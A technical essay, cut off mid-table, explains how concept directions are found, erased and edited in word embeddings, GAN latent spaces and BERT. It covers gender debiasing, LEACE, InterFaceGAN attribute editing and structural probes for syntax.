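A word's scores are the amounts of each difference that add up to its vector. Projecting the word onto each difference separately can give other scores, because it counts any overlap between the differences twice. Suppose an embedding had two dimensions and two pairs, "large" and "small", and "heavy" and "light", whose differences have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6. For a word whose vector equals the size difference, separate projections give 1 on size and 0.6 on weight, while solving for the amounts gives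 1 and 0.

With 1,468 pairs in 300 dimensions, the equation has infinitely many solutions. Mathew and colleagues use the pseudo-inverse, which picks the solution with the smallest sum of squares:

$$e = D\,(D^\top D)^{-1} v$$

Each score is again the dot product of one pair's difference with *v*, but *v* is first rescaled to shrink the directions in which many of the pair differences point. The score is spread across pairs with similar meanings, so the concepts no longer separate cleanly, as they did in the two-pair example. With close to 300 pairs, some combinations of differences nearly cancel out, and the solution has huge scores of opposite sign. Mathew and colleagues call the results in this range unreliable and leave them out of their plots.

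The named vectors did about as well as the originals when other programs used them. With word2vec, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 82.1% on classifying sentence sentiment and fell from 74.0% to 70.4% on analogies. These results don't test the names, because multiplying the scores by $D^\top$ gives back the original vector exactly, so a linear classifier can do whatever it could do before. The same would be true of 1,468 pairs of arbitrary words, as long as their differences span all 300 dimensions.

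Cosines between words change because the new coordinates are not a rotation of the old ones. GloVe's agreement with human similarity ratings rose on seven of nine test sets, while word2vec's fell on eight. On one set of related words, word2vec's rank correlation with human ratings dropped from 0.64 to 0.55.

A better test of the names used human judges. For each of 100 words, three people saw ten antonym pairs, five with the word's largest scores (positive or negative) and five from the bottom half of its ranking, and picked the five that best described the word. Their favourite was among POLAR's five for 88% of the words, compared with 50% by chance. Their top five matched all of POLAR's five for 9% of the words, compared with less than 1% by chance, though the judges agreed with each other on only 2.4 pairs on average. The pairs with the largest scores are therefore usually relevant to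 the word, although the top pairs for "phone" include "dumb"/"philosophical" as well as "mobile"/"stationary". The experiment does not show that a scale puts words in the right order, which is what Grand and colleagues measured.

A name can also be misleading if the axis contains part of another concept. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) labels each axis with a single word, but in preliminary experiments these axes also encoded grammar. To remove it, Templeton built eleven grammatical vectors, such as the average of all nouns, made them mutually perpendicular, and projected them out of every other axis. No axis lost more than half its length, and half of them lost less than 20%. Researchers who edit images use a similar subtraction to hold one attribute fixed while changing another.

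### The gender direction

Projection recovers gender best, even for professions and sports, which have no gender by definition. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, treated this as a defect to repair. They used word2vec vectors trained on Google News and scaled to length 1. The offset from "man" to "woman" is close to the offset from "computer programmer" to "homemaker". A search engine that uses such vectors might rank John's page above Mary's in a search for computer scientists, even if the pages differ only in the name.

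The method first finds a gender direction. It takes ten word pairs, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John", and computes the difference between the two vectors in each pair. The gender direction *g* is the first principal component of these differences, meaning the unit vector whose squared dot products with the differences have the largest sum. This component explained most of the variance among the ten differences, whereas ten random vectors show no such dominant component.

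Professions lie along the line from "he" to "she" much as stereotypes would suggest, with "maestro" and "skipper" near one end and "nurse" and "receptionist" near the other. Their positions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each profession is. But gender is a small part of these vectors. Over 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with *g* was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for random vectors. Removing *g* from a word's vector when the cosine is 0.08 reduces its squared length by only 0.6%.

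The next step, neutralising, projects *g* out of every word that should not have a gender and scales the result back to length 1:

$$w' = \frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w-(w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

Words such as "queen" and "brother" keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues selected 218 gendered words using dictionary definitions, then used a linear classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's three million entries. They treated all other words as neutral.

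Neutralising does not put "babysit" at equal distances from "grandmother" and "grandfather", because those two words differ in more than their component along *g*. A further step, equalising, gives both words of a chosen pair the same components outside the gender direction. Let $\nu$ be the average of the pair with its component along *g* removed. The new vectors are

$$\nu + \sqrt{1-\lVert\nu\rVert^2}\;g \quad\text{and}\quad \nu - \sqrt{1-\lVert\nu\rVert^2}\;g$$

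with the plus sign for the more feminine word. In an invented example with three coordinates for gender, old age and childcare, the steps look like this:

| | babysit | grandmother | grandfather | babysit · grandmother | babysit · grandfather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.63 | −0.17 |
| Neutralised | (0, 0, 1) | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 | 0 |
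| Equalised | (0, 0, 1) | (0.65, 0.72, 0.24) | (−0.65, 0.72, 0.24) | 0.24 | 0.24 |

After neutralising, "babysit" is still closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", because the vector for "grandmother" has a larger childcare component. Equalising gives both words the same childcare component, but it also removes legitimate differences, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb (to grandfather a regulation). Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offer a softer version that balances removing gender against preserving the original dot products, but it removed less of the bias.

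To test the treatment, they had a program generate the 150 best analogies to "she" and "he", and ten crowd workers judged whether each one was stereotyped. A majority said yes for 19% of the analogies before the treatment and 6% after. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by less than half a point, which is unsurprising because the treatment removes so little of each vector.

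### Gender in the treated vectors

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two such debiasing methods and found that both mostly hid the bias rather than removing it. They could still recover gender from the distances between supposedly neutral words. They concluded that people should not trust the existing methods to produce gender-neutral vectors.

Neutralising and equalising make "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she", provided that "he" and "she" are one of the equalised pairs, but they do not constrain the distance from "nurse" to "receptionist" or "hairdresser". If words with feminine stereotypes also resemble each other in ways that *g* does not capture, they stay close together after the treatment, and anyone who knows the gender association of a few of them can infer it for the rest. The usual measure of bias does not detect this similarity because it uses the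 same direction *g* as the treatment, so it is zero by construction for neutralised words.

Weak traces of gender in many directions can together reveal a word's gender association even after *g* is projected out. Suppose two groups of neutral words, one stereotypically female and one stereotypically male, lie two standard deviations apart along *g* and half a standard deviation apart along each of 24 directions perpendicular to it and to each other. If the scores are normally distributed, independent and equally spread, a threshold along *g* sorts 84% of the words correctly, and a threshold along any one of the others sorts 60%. The best combination of all 25 directions sorts 94% correctly. After *g* is projected out, the other 24 together still sort 89% correctly, although each alone is only weakly related to gender.

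In this example, *g* is nearly enough to read the stereotype, but removing *g* hardly hides it. The ten word pairs give *g* as the direction in which "she" differs from "he". Feminine professions may differ from masculine ones in a direction that only partly overlaps with *g*, in which case removing *g* leaves the rest of that difference in place.

### Iterative nullspace projection

One reply to this finding was to keep deleting directions until nothing readable remains. Ravfogel and colleagues proposed such an algorithm, iterative nullspace projection, in 2020. It starts from vectors with labels, such as words with feminine and masculine associations, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label. It then projects the classifier's direction out of all the vectors and trains a new classifier on what is left. The rounds continue until a new classifier does no better than guessing. Each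 classifier works only with the coordinates that its predecessors left over, so the deleted directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are perpendicular to one another, and the whole treatment is a single matrix:

$$P = I - \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i u_i^\top$$

Unlike the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, this one searches for any direction from which a linear classifier can predict the label, including directions nobody would think to name. It works on any labelled vectors, and researchers have also applied it to BERT's vectors to test whether the model relies on grammatical information.

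The drawback is that a classifier's direction can contain other concepts. The stretched four-word example from the beginning, in which a linear support vector machine reads gender along (1, 2) although gender alone varies along (2, 1), illustrates this. The middle column below shows the result of projecting out the classifier's direction:

| Word | Before | Classifier's direction projected out | LEACE |
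|---|---|---|---|
| woman | (0, 1.41) | (−0.57, 0.28) | (−1.41, 0.71) |
| girl | (2.83, 0) | (2.26, −1.13) | (1.41, −0.71) |
| man | (−2.83, 0) | (−2.26, 1.13) | (−1.41, 0.71) |
| boy | (0, −1.41) | (0.57, −0.28) | (1.41, −0.71) |

The classifier was perfect, but removing its direction does not remove gender. The words now lie on a line in the order "man", "woman", "boy", "girl", and the female and male averages still differ. A threshold between "boy" and "girl" classifies three of the four words correctly by gender. Another round would delete the only direction left, putting all four words at zero and destroying age along with gender. In 300 dimensions the loss is less drastic, but every round still removes a whole dimension and whatever else it encodes.

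### LEACE

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, avoids the repeated rounds by making the groups' average vectors equal. This is necessary and sufficient to erase a label from linear predictors. A linear predictor's average output for a group of words equals its output at the group's average vector. With a convex loss, such as squared error or the logistic loss that probes commonly use, outputs that vary around an average never do better than giving that average every time. So if the female and male words have the same average vector, no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant output. If the averages differ, some linear predictor can.

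Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two group averages. Before erasure, every direction that is not perpendicular to $\Delta$ gives some information about the label, and this includes nearly all directions. One of them may be enough to read the concept, but erasing the concept requires removing the information from all of them. Projecting out $\Delta$ would do this in one step, but projecting out a good classifier's direction generally would not, because that direction also depends on how widely the words spread in each direction.

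LEACE makes the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible, as measured by the average squared distance. For this it needs the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the vectors vary in each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. For a label with two values, the formula is

$$x' = x - \Delta\,\frac{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\Delta}$$

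where $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors. The fraction estimates how female a word is by reading it along $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, the direction that separates the groups best relative to the overall spread. The method then subtracts that amount of $\Delta$. It therefore reads along one direction and makes the change along another. In the four-word example, $\Delta$ points along (2, 1). The variances are 4 and 1, so $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$ points along (1, 2), the classifier's direction. After the treatment, "woman" coincides with "man" and "girl" with "boy", while the two age groups remain apart. Projecting out $\Delta$ at a right angle would also merge these pairs, but the average squared movement would be 3.4 instead of 2.5.

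The covariance matrix for 300-number vectors has 45,150 distinct entries, so estimating it requires vectors for many words, but the words don't need labels. The averages are exactly equal only for the words used in the estimates, and approximately equal for new words. The guarantee covers only the erased label, so erasing the difference between "king" and "queen" may not erase the difference between masculine and feminine professions.

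Nonlinear predictors may still recover the label, because two groups can have the same average and otherwise be distributed quite differently. This happens easily when concepts are correlated. Suppose each vector consists of one number for gender (+1 for female) and one for age (+1 for adult), and the vocabulary contains three words for women, one for a girl, one for a man and three for boys. The average female word is then also older than the average male word, so $\Delta$ contains some age. LEACE sets every word's gender number to zero and shifts its age number to compensate:

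| Words | Age before | Age after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a man | +1 | 1.5 |
| 3 for women | +1 | 0.5 |
| 3 for boys | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1 for a girl | −1 | −1.5 |

The female and male averages are now both zero, and a logistic probe can do no better than give every word a 50% chance of being female. Yet the four kinds of words are at four different points, so a predictor that can treat each point separately recovers gender without error. Even classing every word above zero as female gets six of the eight words right. This is consistent with the guarantee, which is about loss, not accuracy.

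The threshold succeeds because it separates words by age, and most of the adults in this vocabulary are women. A better erasure method could not change this as long as the vectors still encode age, because guessing "female" for adults and "male" for children is right for six of the eight words. Hiding gender from every predictor would require removing age as well.

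## Face attributes in PG-GAN's latent space

Editing a face requires less than erasing a concept. To edit age, we need a step in PG-GAN's latent space that makes a face older without changing its gender or adding glasses, but age can still be predictable from the latent codes. Finding a direction is harder than it is for words, because a vocabulary contains pairs such as "he" and "she", whereas nobody knows in advance which two latent codes give the same face with and without a beard. There are also no labelled latent codes to start from, since the labels come with photographs and the latent codes come with generated faces.

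### TL-GAN

In 2018 Guan used a classifier to link PG-GAN's latent codes to features of the generated faces. The Insight blog post *Generating custom photo-realistic faces using AI* describes the method, TL-GAN (transparent latent-space GAN). Guan left NVIDIA's trained PG-GAN unchanged and trained a separate network to recognise 40 features in CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs behind CelebA-HQ. PG-GAN then generated faces from random codes, and the classifier labelled them. Guan fitted a regression to predict each label from the 512 numbers in the code, and used the vector of regression slopes as the axis for that feature. Finding the axes took about an hour on a machine with one graphics card, whereas training a new generator with labels built in can take days or weeks.

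Because the coordinates of the codes are uncorrelated and equally spread, each slope in a linear regression is proportional to the covariance between its coordinate and the label. For normally distributed codes, the slopes also give the label's average rate of change along each coordinate, so together they point in the direction where a small step raises the label most on average. Word vectors are spread unevenly, so the stretched four-word example needed one direction for reading gender and another for changing it.

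Even so, Guan's axes were entangled. Moving a code to reduce the beard also made the face more female, and the axes for hairline and wavy hair had similar side effects. CelebA contains hardly any bearded women, so beards and masculinity also tend to appear together in the faces produced by a generator trained on it. Guan projected the gender and age axes out of all the others, after which changing the beard on the example face no longer changed its gender.

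TL-GAN was a three-week project. The post has pictures and an interactive demonstration but no measurements, so it shows that the method can work on a chosen face, but not how often it works.

### InterFaceGAN

Shen and colleagues also used a classifier to label generated faces, but they measured the results. Their method, InterFaceGAN, covers five attributes, whose positive directions are turning right, laughing, getting old, becoming male and wearing eyeglasses. They trained the classifier, a standard image-recognition network (ResNet-50), on CelebA's labels. It also locates the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth, and they used these positions to compute how far the head is turned.

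*Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* generated 500,000 faces from random codes and scored each one for every attribute. It used so many partly because PG-GAN rarely produces faces with glasses. For each attribute, it kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and set aside the other 96%, because the scorer is unreliable on ambiguous cases such as middle-aged faces. It then trained a linear support vector machine on the codes of 14,000 of these faces to find the flat boundary that separates the two groups with the widest margin. The unit vector perpendicular to that boundary is the attribute's direction.

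Shen and colleagues also labelled 4,000 badly generated faces by hand, rather than with a classifier, and used the labels to find a direction for image quality. Moving a flawed face's latent code along this direction corrected some of the flaws.

They tested each boundary on the 6,000 clear cases that they had held back and on the 480,000 faces that they had set aside:

| Correctly classified | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
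|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 100.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| All other faces | 90.3% | 78.5% | 75.3% | 84.2% | 80.1% |

Most of the gap between 97.9% and 75.3% accuracy follows from the choice of test faces. Suppose that a face's age score and its code's position along the age direction follow a joint normal distribution, and that each is split into "old" and "young" at its median. An accuracy of 75.3% then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. With the same correlation, the two labels would agree on about 99% of the faces in the top and bottom 2% of scores, close to the 97.9% that Shen and colleagues measured. A single straight direction with a lot of scatter around it can therefore account for both figures. However, at this correlation the direction explains only about half the variance in the age scores. The other half reflects scoring errors and any influence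 of the code on age that a single direction cannot capture.

The 80.1% accuracy for eyeglasses is harder to interpret. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) report in *InterFaceGAN*, an extended account of the method, that the boundaries pass close to the origin. Such a boundary puts about half of all random codes on the glasses side, so it can classify 80.1% of the faces correctly only if at least 30% of them are labelled as wearing glasses. But glasses are rare in PG-GAN's output. Either the labels counted too many faces as wearing glasses, or this boundary lies further from the origin than the others.

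### Correlated attributes

Shen and colleagues measured entanglement both by the cosine between each pair of directions and by the correlation between each pair of scores over all 500,000 generated faces.

| Attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
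| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Smile and eyeglasses | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Smile and age | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Pose and any other | −0.06 to −0.04 | −0.02 to 0.00 |

The directions for pose and smile are nearly as unrelated to the other attributes' directions as random directions would be. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. The directions for age, gender and eyeglasses overlap heavily with one another.

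The two columns match for a mathematical reason. Suppose each score is a multiple of the code's position along the attribute's direction, so that $s_i = \lambda_i\, n_i \cdot z$. If the coordinates of *z* are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the covariance of two scores is $\lambda_i \lambda_j\, n_i \cdot n_j$, and their correlation is

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\lambda_i \lambda_j\, n_i \cdot n_j}{\lambda_i \lambda_j} = n_i \cdot n_j$$

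which is the cosine between the directions. The match is therefore evidence that the attributes vary roughly along straight lines. The correlations between the entangled attributes are all a little lower than the cosines, as one would expect if the scores also vary in ways that the directions miss.

The same equation explains why PG-GAN is entangled. Suppose age and gender have a correlation of 0.42 in the training photographs, and the generator reproduces it. If both attributes vary along straight lines, the angle between their directions must have a cosine of 0.42, which makes it 65 degrees. Better training on the same photographs would not make the directions perpendicular, because the codes come from a fixed, round distribution and only the angle can produce the correlation. Shen and colleagues ran the scorer on the real photographs and found correlations very close to those among generated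 faces.

Generators trained on different photographs entangle attributes differently. Smile and gender are nearly independent in CelebA-HQ, the training set for PG-GAN, but correlated in FFHQ, a more varied set of faces on which NVIDIA trained StyleGAN. Moving a code along the male direction lowered the smile score by 0.24 in StyleGAN's *z* but by only 0.07 in PG-GAN. The two generators also differ in design, so the training photographs may not explain the whole difference, but the larger drop in StyleGAN is consistent with the correlation in FFHQ.

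### Conditional manipulation

To change attribute 1 without attribute 2, Shen and colleagues subtract from the first direction its component along the second:

$$n_1 - (n_1 \cdot n_2)\, n_2$$

An edit along this new direction is called conditional manipulation. The formula is the same as for projecting gender out of word vectors, but here it is applied to the direction of the edit, not to the latent codes, so the codes keep all their information about gender.

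Let *a*, *g* and *e* be the unit vectors for age, gender and eyeglasses. Their cosines are 0.49 for age and gender, 0.52 for gender and eyeglasses, and 0.38 for age and eyeglasses. Removing gender from age gives $a - 0.49\,g$, which has length $\sqrt{1-0.49^2} = 0.87$. Its dot product with *e* is 0.38 − 0.49 × 0.52 = 0.125, and dividing by the length gives a cosine of 0.14, down from 0.38. Removing gender also removes most of the overlap with eyeglasses because much of what the age and eyeglasses directions share is masculinity.

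It is tempting to remove both by subtracting 0.49*g* and 0.38*e*. But *g* and *e* overlap, so this removes their common part twice. The result has a dot product of −0.20 with *g* and −0.25 with *e*, and moving along it would make a face older, more feminine and less likely to wear glasses. The correct amounts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ satisfy

$$\alpha + 0.52\,\beta = 0.49 \qquad 0.52\,\alpha + \beta = 0.38$$

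and come to 0.40 and 0.17. The direction $a - 0.40\,g - 0.17\,e$ is perpendicular to both *g* and *e*, and it keeps 86% of the original length. For the same change in the age score, a step along it must be 16% longer than a step along *a*.

That is a small loss, but it rises steeply with the overlap. If two directions had a cosine of 0.9, removing one would leave 44% of the other, and the step would have to be 2.3 times as long to have the same effect. Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation*, use the same projection in a diffusion autoencoder, a newer kind of face generator. They warn that the projection can weaken an edit when attributes genuinely overlap, and they choose by experiment which directions to remove.

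Shen and colleagues show the effect of projection in pictures. Without projection, a woman's face turned male as it aged, but with it the face stayed female. Projection also stopped added glasses from changing age and gender. However, it protects only the attributes someone has named and labelled. When Shen and colleagues changed gender in one picture while holding age and eyeglasses fixed, the hair blended into the background. They suggest that a further direction, found with a classifier for backgrounds, might prevent this.

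Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, worked out how far to move. They wanted to reverse one score and keep another the same, for example to take the glasses off a face without removing its hat. Let *c* be the cosine between the two directions. A step of size *t* along $n_1 - c\,n_2$ changes the first score by $t(1-c^2)$ and the second by $t(c-c) = 0$. Reversing a first score of $s_1$ means changing it by $-2s_1$, so

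$$z' = z - \frac{2\,s_1}{1-c^2}\,(n_1 - c\,n_2)$$

Ramaswamy and colleagues used a PG-GAN generator trained on CelebA to make 160,000 pairs of faces this way, so that the two attributes were no longer correlated in the generated set. Classifiers trained on both these faces and real ones did better on several measures of fairness and were about as accurate overall. This is indirect evidence that the projection separates the attributes well enough to be useful, although the researchers note that attributes other than the two in the formula can still change.

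In *An Assessment of GANs for Identity-related Applications* (2020), researchers used PG-GAN to make ten pictures of each of 1,000 invented people, varying pose, smile and glasses. For glasses, they chose a published direction that already had gender projected out, to help keep each person recognisable.

### Scores after an edit

The extended paper adds a numerical test. Shen and colleagues moved the codes of 2,000 faces along each original direction, without projection, and scored the new faces. The average changes for the three entangled attributes in PG-GAN were:

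| Direction of the edit | Change in age score | Change in gender score | Change in eyeglasses score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| More male | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

Moving along the eyeglasses direction raised the gender score more than the eyeglasses score. The effects also look asymmetric, since adding glasses raised the age score by 0.19 while ageing raised the eyeglasses score by only 0.08.

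Much of this imbalance arises because the eyeglasses score is hard to move. Even the eyeglasses direction raised it by only 0.24, perhaps because most faces start far from having glasses. If all the edits had the same length, dividing each number by the largest one in its column gives a fairer comparison. Ageing then moves the eyeglasses score 0.33 times as much as the eyeglasses direction does, and adding glasses moves the age score 0.38 times as much as the age direction does. Both ratios are near the cosine of 0.38. Gender and eyeglasses fit less well, with a cosine of 0.52 but ratios of 0.33 and 0.63, which would be equal if the attributes were linear. The linear model therefore predicts which attributes will change together, but only roughly by how much.

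### What the scorer learned from CelebA

The correlations, the ratings of the edited faces and the choice of faces for training the directions all came from the scorer. It was trained on celebrity photographs that contain the correlations in question. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that classifiers use such correlations. If people in a collection of photographs often wear hats and glasses together, for example, a hat detector may rely on the glasses and miss a hat on a face without them.

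If the scorer rates faces with glasses as older, the directions for age and eyeglasses would have a positive cosine even if the generator kept the two attributes separate. The scorer would also exaggerate the correlation in real photographs, so the agreement between real faces, generated faces and directions doesn't rule out this bias. The edited pictures are better evidence that the generator itself is entangled, because anyone can see PG-GAN's faces become male as they age. It is unknown how much of each cosine comes from the generator and how much from the scorer.

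The labels in CelebA cause a different problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked through the photographs and found that the label "young" depends on gender. Some men labelled young look clearly older than some women labelled not young. They found similar inconsistencies in other labels, including "attractive", "pointy nose" and "receding hair". A scorer that learned this pattern for "young" would rate a man as younger than a woman who looks the same age. Editing a woman's face to be male while holding the age score fixed would then make the face look older. This would happen even if the projection were computed correctly, because the score does not measure apparent age.

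Correlations in the training photographs also affect which faces PG-GAN can generate. Guan warned that a generator trained on Hollywood celebrities is good at generating mostly white, attractive faces. Moving along a direction in the latent space can only produce the kinds of faces the generator has learned.

### Long moves

Shen and colleagues found that edits work well near the boundary, but that beyond about 5 units the face no longer looks like the same person. A random code usually lies within a unit or two of zero along any given direction, and exceeds 5 less than once in a million draws. PG-GAN was therefore hardly ever trained on such codes, and nothing ensured that it would produce sensible faces from them. PG-GAN also rescales every code to a fixed length, so the original code contributes less as the step grows. At the limit only the direction is left, and every face turns into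 the same extreme example. Shen and colleagues generated these extremes by using the direction as the code.

Moderate edits also affect identity. Shen and colleagues ran faces through a face-recognition network before and after an edit, then measured the cosine distance between the two resulting 256-number vectors.

| Edit | PG-GAN | StyleGAN's *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Pose | 0.48 | 0.46 |
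| Age | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Gender | 0.61 | 0.40 |

Turning a person's head does not change their identity, so part of each distance arises because the recognition network handles poses and glasses poorly. But the distance for age falls by almost half in StyleGAN's *w*, where concepts are less entangled, while the distance for pose hardly changes. This suggests that an age edit in PG-GAN also changes facial features that have little to do with age.

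One possible remedy is to follow a curved path. *Hijack-GAN* (2020) proposes a method that recalculates the direction at every step. On PG-GAN, it performed about as well as InterFaceGAN for eyeglasses and gender, and distorted the face less for smile and age. The paper also reports that InterFaceGAN changed the smile when adding glasses, even when projection was used to hold the smile fixed. The smile and eyeglasses directions have a cosine of −0.05, so if the attributes followed straight lines, adding glasses would barely change the smile, with or without projection. These comparisons come from the paper that proposes the competing method, and many were judged by looking at sample faces.

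*Learning a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Over the Latent Space* (2020) reports that curved paths through PG-GAN's latent space separate age from gender better than straight ones. But the program that chose these paths was also penalised in training for changing the person's identity. InterFaceGAN's directions have no such safeguard, so the penalty may explain the improvement as much as the curvature does. *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space* (2025) still fits a straight line to people's ages in years in StyleGAN2's *w* space, but cautions that the codes may not follow age linearly.

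### Real photographs

All of these edits start from a generated face. Editing a photograph first requires inversion, which means finding a code that reproduces it. Shen and colleagues tried two inversion methods with PG-GAN. One adjusts a code step by step until the generated image matches the photograph, and the other trains a second network to predict the code. Both gave poor likenesses. The generator tended to produce a Western face even when the photograph showed an East Asian person. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the generator's training data and the photographs they tried. The attribute directions still worked on the reconstructed faces, but those faces did not preserve the identities of the people in the photographs.

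StyleGAN did much better. Its image network has 18 layers that each receive a copy of *w*, and Shen and colleagues adjusted each copy separately, so they had 9,216 numbers to fit to the photograph, compared with 512 for PG-GAN. The search took about three minutes per image. A different model, with an encoder trained together with its generator, took less than a tenth of a second but preserved the person's identity and facial details less well.

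### An age direction that includes eyeglasses

The directions in StyleGAN's *w* are almost all perpendicular to one another, but moving a code towards old age still added eyeglasses to the faces. The edit raised the age score by 0.54, the eyeglasses score by 0.20 and the gender score by only 0.03. In StyleGAN's *z* the eyeglasses score rose by 0.32, so *w* reduces the problem without removing it. Projection separated age from eyeglasses in *z*, where the two directions overlapped. It left the result in *w* unchanged because the age direction had almost no component along the eyeglasses direction to subtract.

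Shen and colleagues describe this as an age direction that already includes eyeglasses. They suggest that *w* has a more complicated distribution than *z*, so linear classifiers may place the boundaries inaccurately and a nonlinear classifier might help. The contrast with PG-GAN's *z* supports this. Because *z* spreads equally in all directions, the cosine between two attribute directions has to reflect the correlation between the attributes. In *w* the codes themselves can be correlated, so two attributes can vary together even if the directions that detect them are perpendicular. Projection would then have to remove the direction in which the generator adds glasses, but the support vector machine finds the direction that best detects them.

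In *Interactively Assessing Disentanglement in GANs*, Jeong, Liu and Berger (2022) independently found the same entanglement in StyleGAN. Their tool follows many faces along a direction and plots about 40 attribute scores for each, again from classifiers trained on CelebA. Along a "young" direction found with InterFaceGAN's method, many faces became female and lost their glasses. The side effects varied between faces, so that in one example only the age changed, in another the smile changed as well, and in a third the glasses vanished. A smile direction mostly increased the smile but added glasses to a few faces. An average score change hides these differences, and a single subtraction cannot correct a side effect that only some faces have.

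*StyleAutoEncoder for manipulating image attributes using pre-trained StyleGAN* (Bedychaj, Tabor and Śmieja, 2024) replaces the straight directions with a small network that converts *w* into new coordinates, one for each labelled attribute, and back again. Bedychaj et al. changed each attribute until a classifier recognised the result or the attempt failed. The method added glasses successfully 90% of the time and removed them 74% of the time. It added a beard successfully 78% of the time, compared with 55% and 67% for two earlier nonlinear methods.

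Kirchner and colleagues also use straight directions but find them differently. They edit action units, which are small facial movements such as raising the inner or outer part of the eyebrow. Many of these occur together, so a direction for one tends to include others. When Kirchner and colleagues have labels for the other movements, they add those labels to the linear model's input along with the latent code. The labels then account for whatever the other movements explain, so the direction for the target movement no longer has to include it. They use projection for attributes without labels in their expression data, such as eyeglasses.

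When conditioning on labels in this way, Kirchner and colleagues leave out labels for attributes that result from several facial movements, such as surprise. Among faces that look equally surprised, a weaker movement of one kind tends to go with a stronger movement of another, so holding surprise fixed would create a correlation that was not there before.

In the generated images, the average absolute correlation between two action units was 0.09, compared with 0.16 in the real images. Each generated face was meant to show exactly one of 12 action units, so the presence of one rules out the others. Even perfect edits would therefore give a correlation of −0.09 between any two action units, rather than zero.

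## Reading grammar and word senses out of BERT

BERT's vector for a word depends on the sentence around it, so a probe needs labels for words in their sentences. Linguists have labeled large collections of text by hand. The Penn Treebank marks the grammar of newspaper sentences, and SemCor marks which dictionary sense a word has each time it appears. BERT's training doesn't use these labels, so if a probe recovers them from BERT's vectors, either BERT learned the information from plain text or the probe learned the task from its own training examples.

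### The structural probe

Unlike gender or age, grammar concerns relations between words. In a dependency tree, every word except the main one is attached to the word it depends on. A blog post on the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In its tree, "was" is one step from "chef", because the chef is out of food, but four steps from "store", the word right beside it in the sentence.

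Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether distances between BERT's vectors match these steps. Let $h_i$ be the vector of the *i*-th word in a sentence. The probe is a matrix *B*, and it computes

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=(h_i-h_j)^\top B^\top B\,(h_i-h_j)$$

which is the ordinary squared distance between $Bh_i$ and $Bh_j$. Training leaves BERT alone and adjusts *B* to minimise

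$$\sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\,d_T(w_i,w_j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\right|$$

where $d_T$ is the number of steps between two words in the tree and |*s*| is the number of words in sentence *s*. The same *B* has to work for every sentence. To turn the predicted distances into a tree, a program links the closest pair of words first, then the next closest, and skips any link that would close a loop.

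In the sentence "Hungry young chefs cook", both adjectives and the verb are linked to "chefs", so "chefs" is one step from every other word, and all other pairs are two steps apart. Suppose a network represented each word as a vector of four numbers: (1, 1, 0, 2) for "hungry", (1, 0, 1, 2) for "young", (1, 0, 0, 0) for "chefs" and (0, 0, 0, 0) for "cook". The fourth number marks adjectives.

| Pair | Steps in the tree | Squared distance between the vectors | Squared distance after *B* |
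|---|---|---|---|
| hungry, young | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| hungry, chefs | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| young, chefs | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| chefs, cook | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| hungry, cook | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| young, cook | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The tree built from the original distances has one wrong link out of three. It correctly links "chefs" to "cook" and one adjective to "chefs", but it links the other adjective to the first adjective instead of to "chefs". A matrix *B* that keeps the first three numbers and drops the fourth makes every distance correct. BERT's coordinates don't separate this neatly, so *B* has to combine many of them.

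Distances alone don't show which of two linked words depends on the other. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second matrix so that the squared length of each transformed vector matches the word's depth, which is its number of steps from the top of the tree. In the example, the squared length of the first three numbers already matches the depth, with 0 for "cook", 1 for "chefs" and 2 for each adjective.

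They tested both probes on the Penn Treebank with vectors from BERT and from ELMo, an earlier contextual embedding built from recurrent networks. For comparison, they tried vectors that contain useful information about words but no learned grammar.

| Vectors | Links recovered | Correlation with tree distances | Main word found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% |
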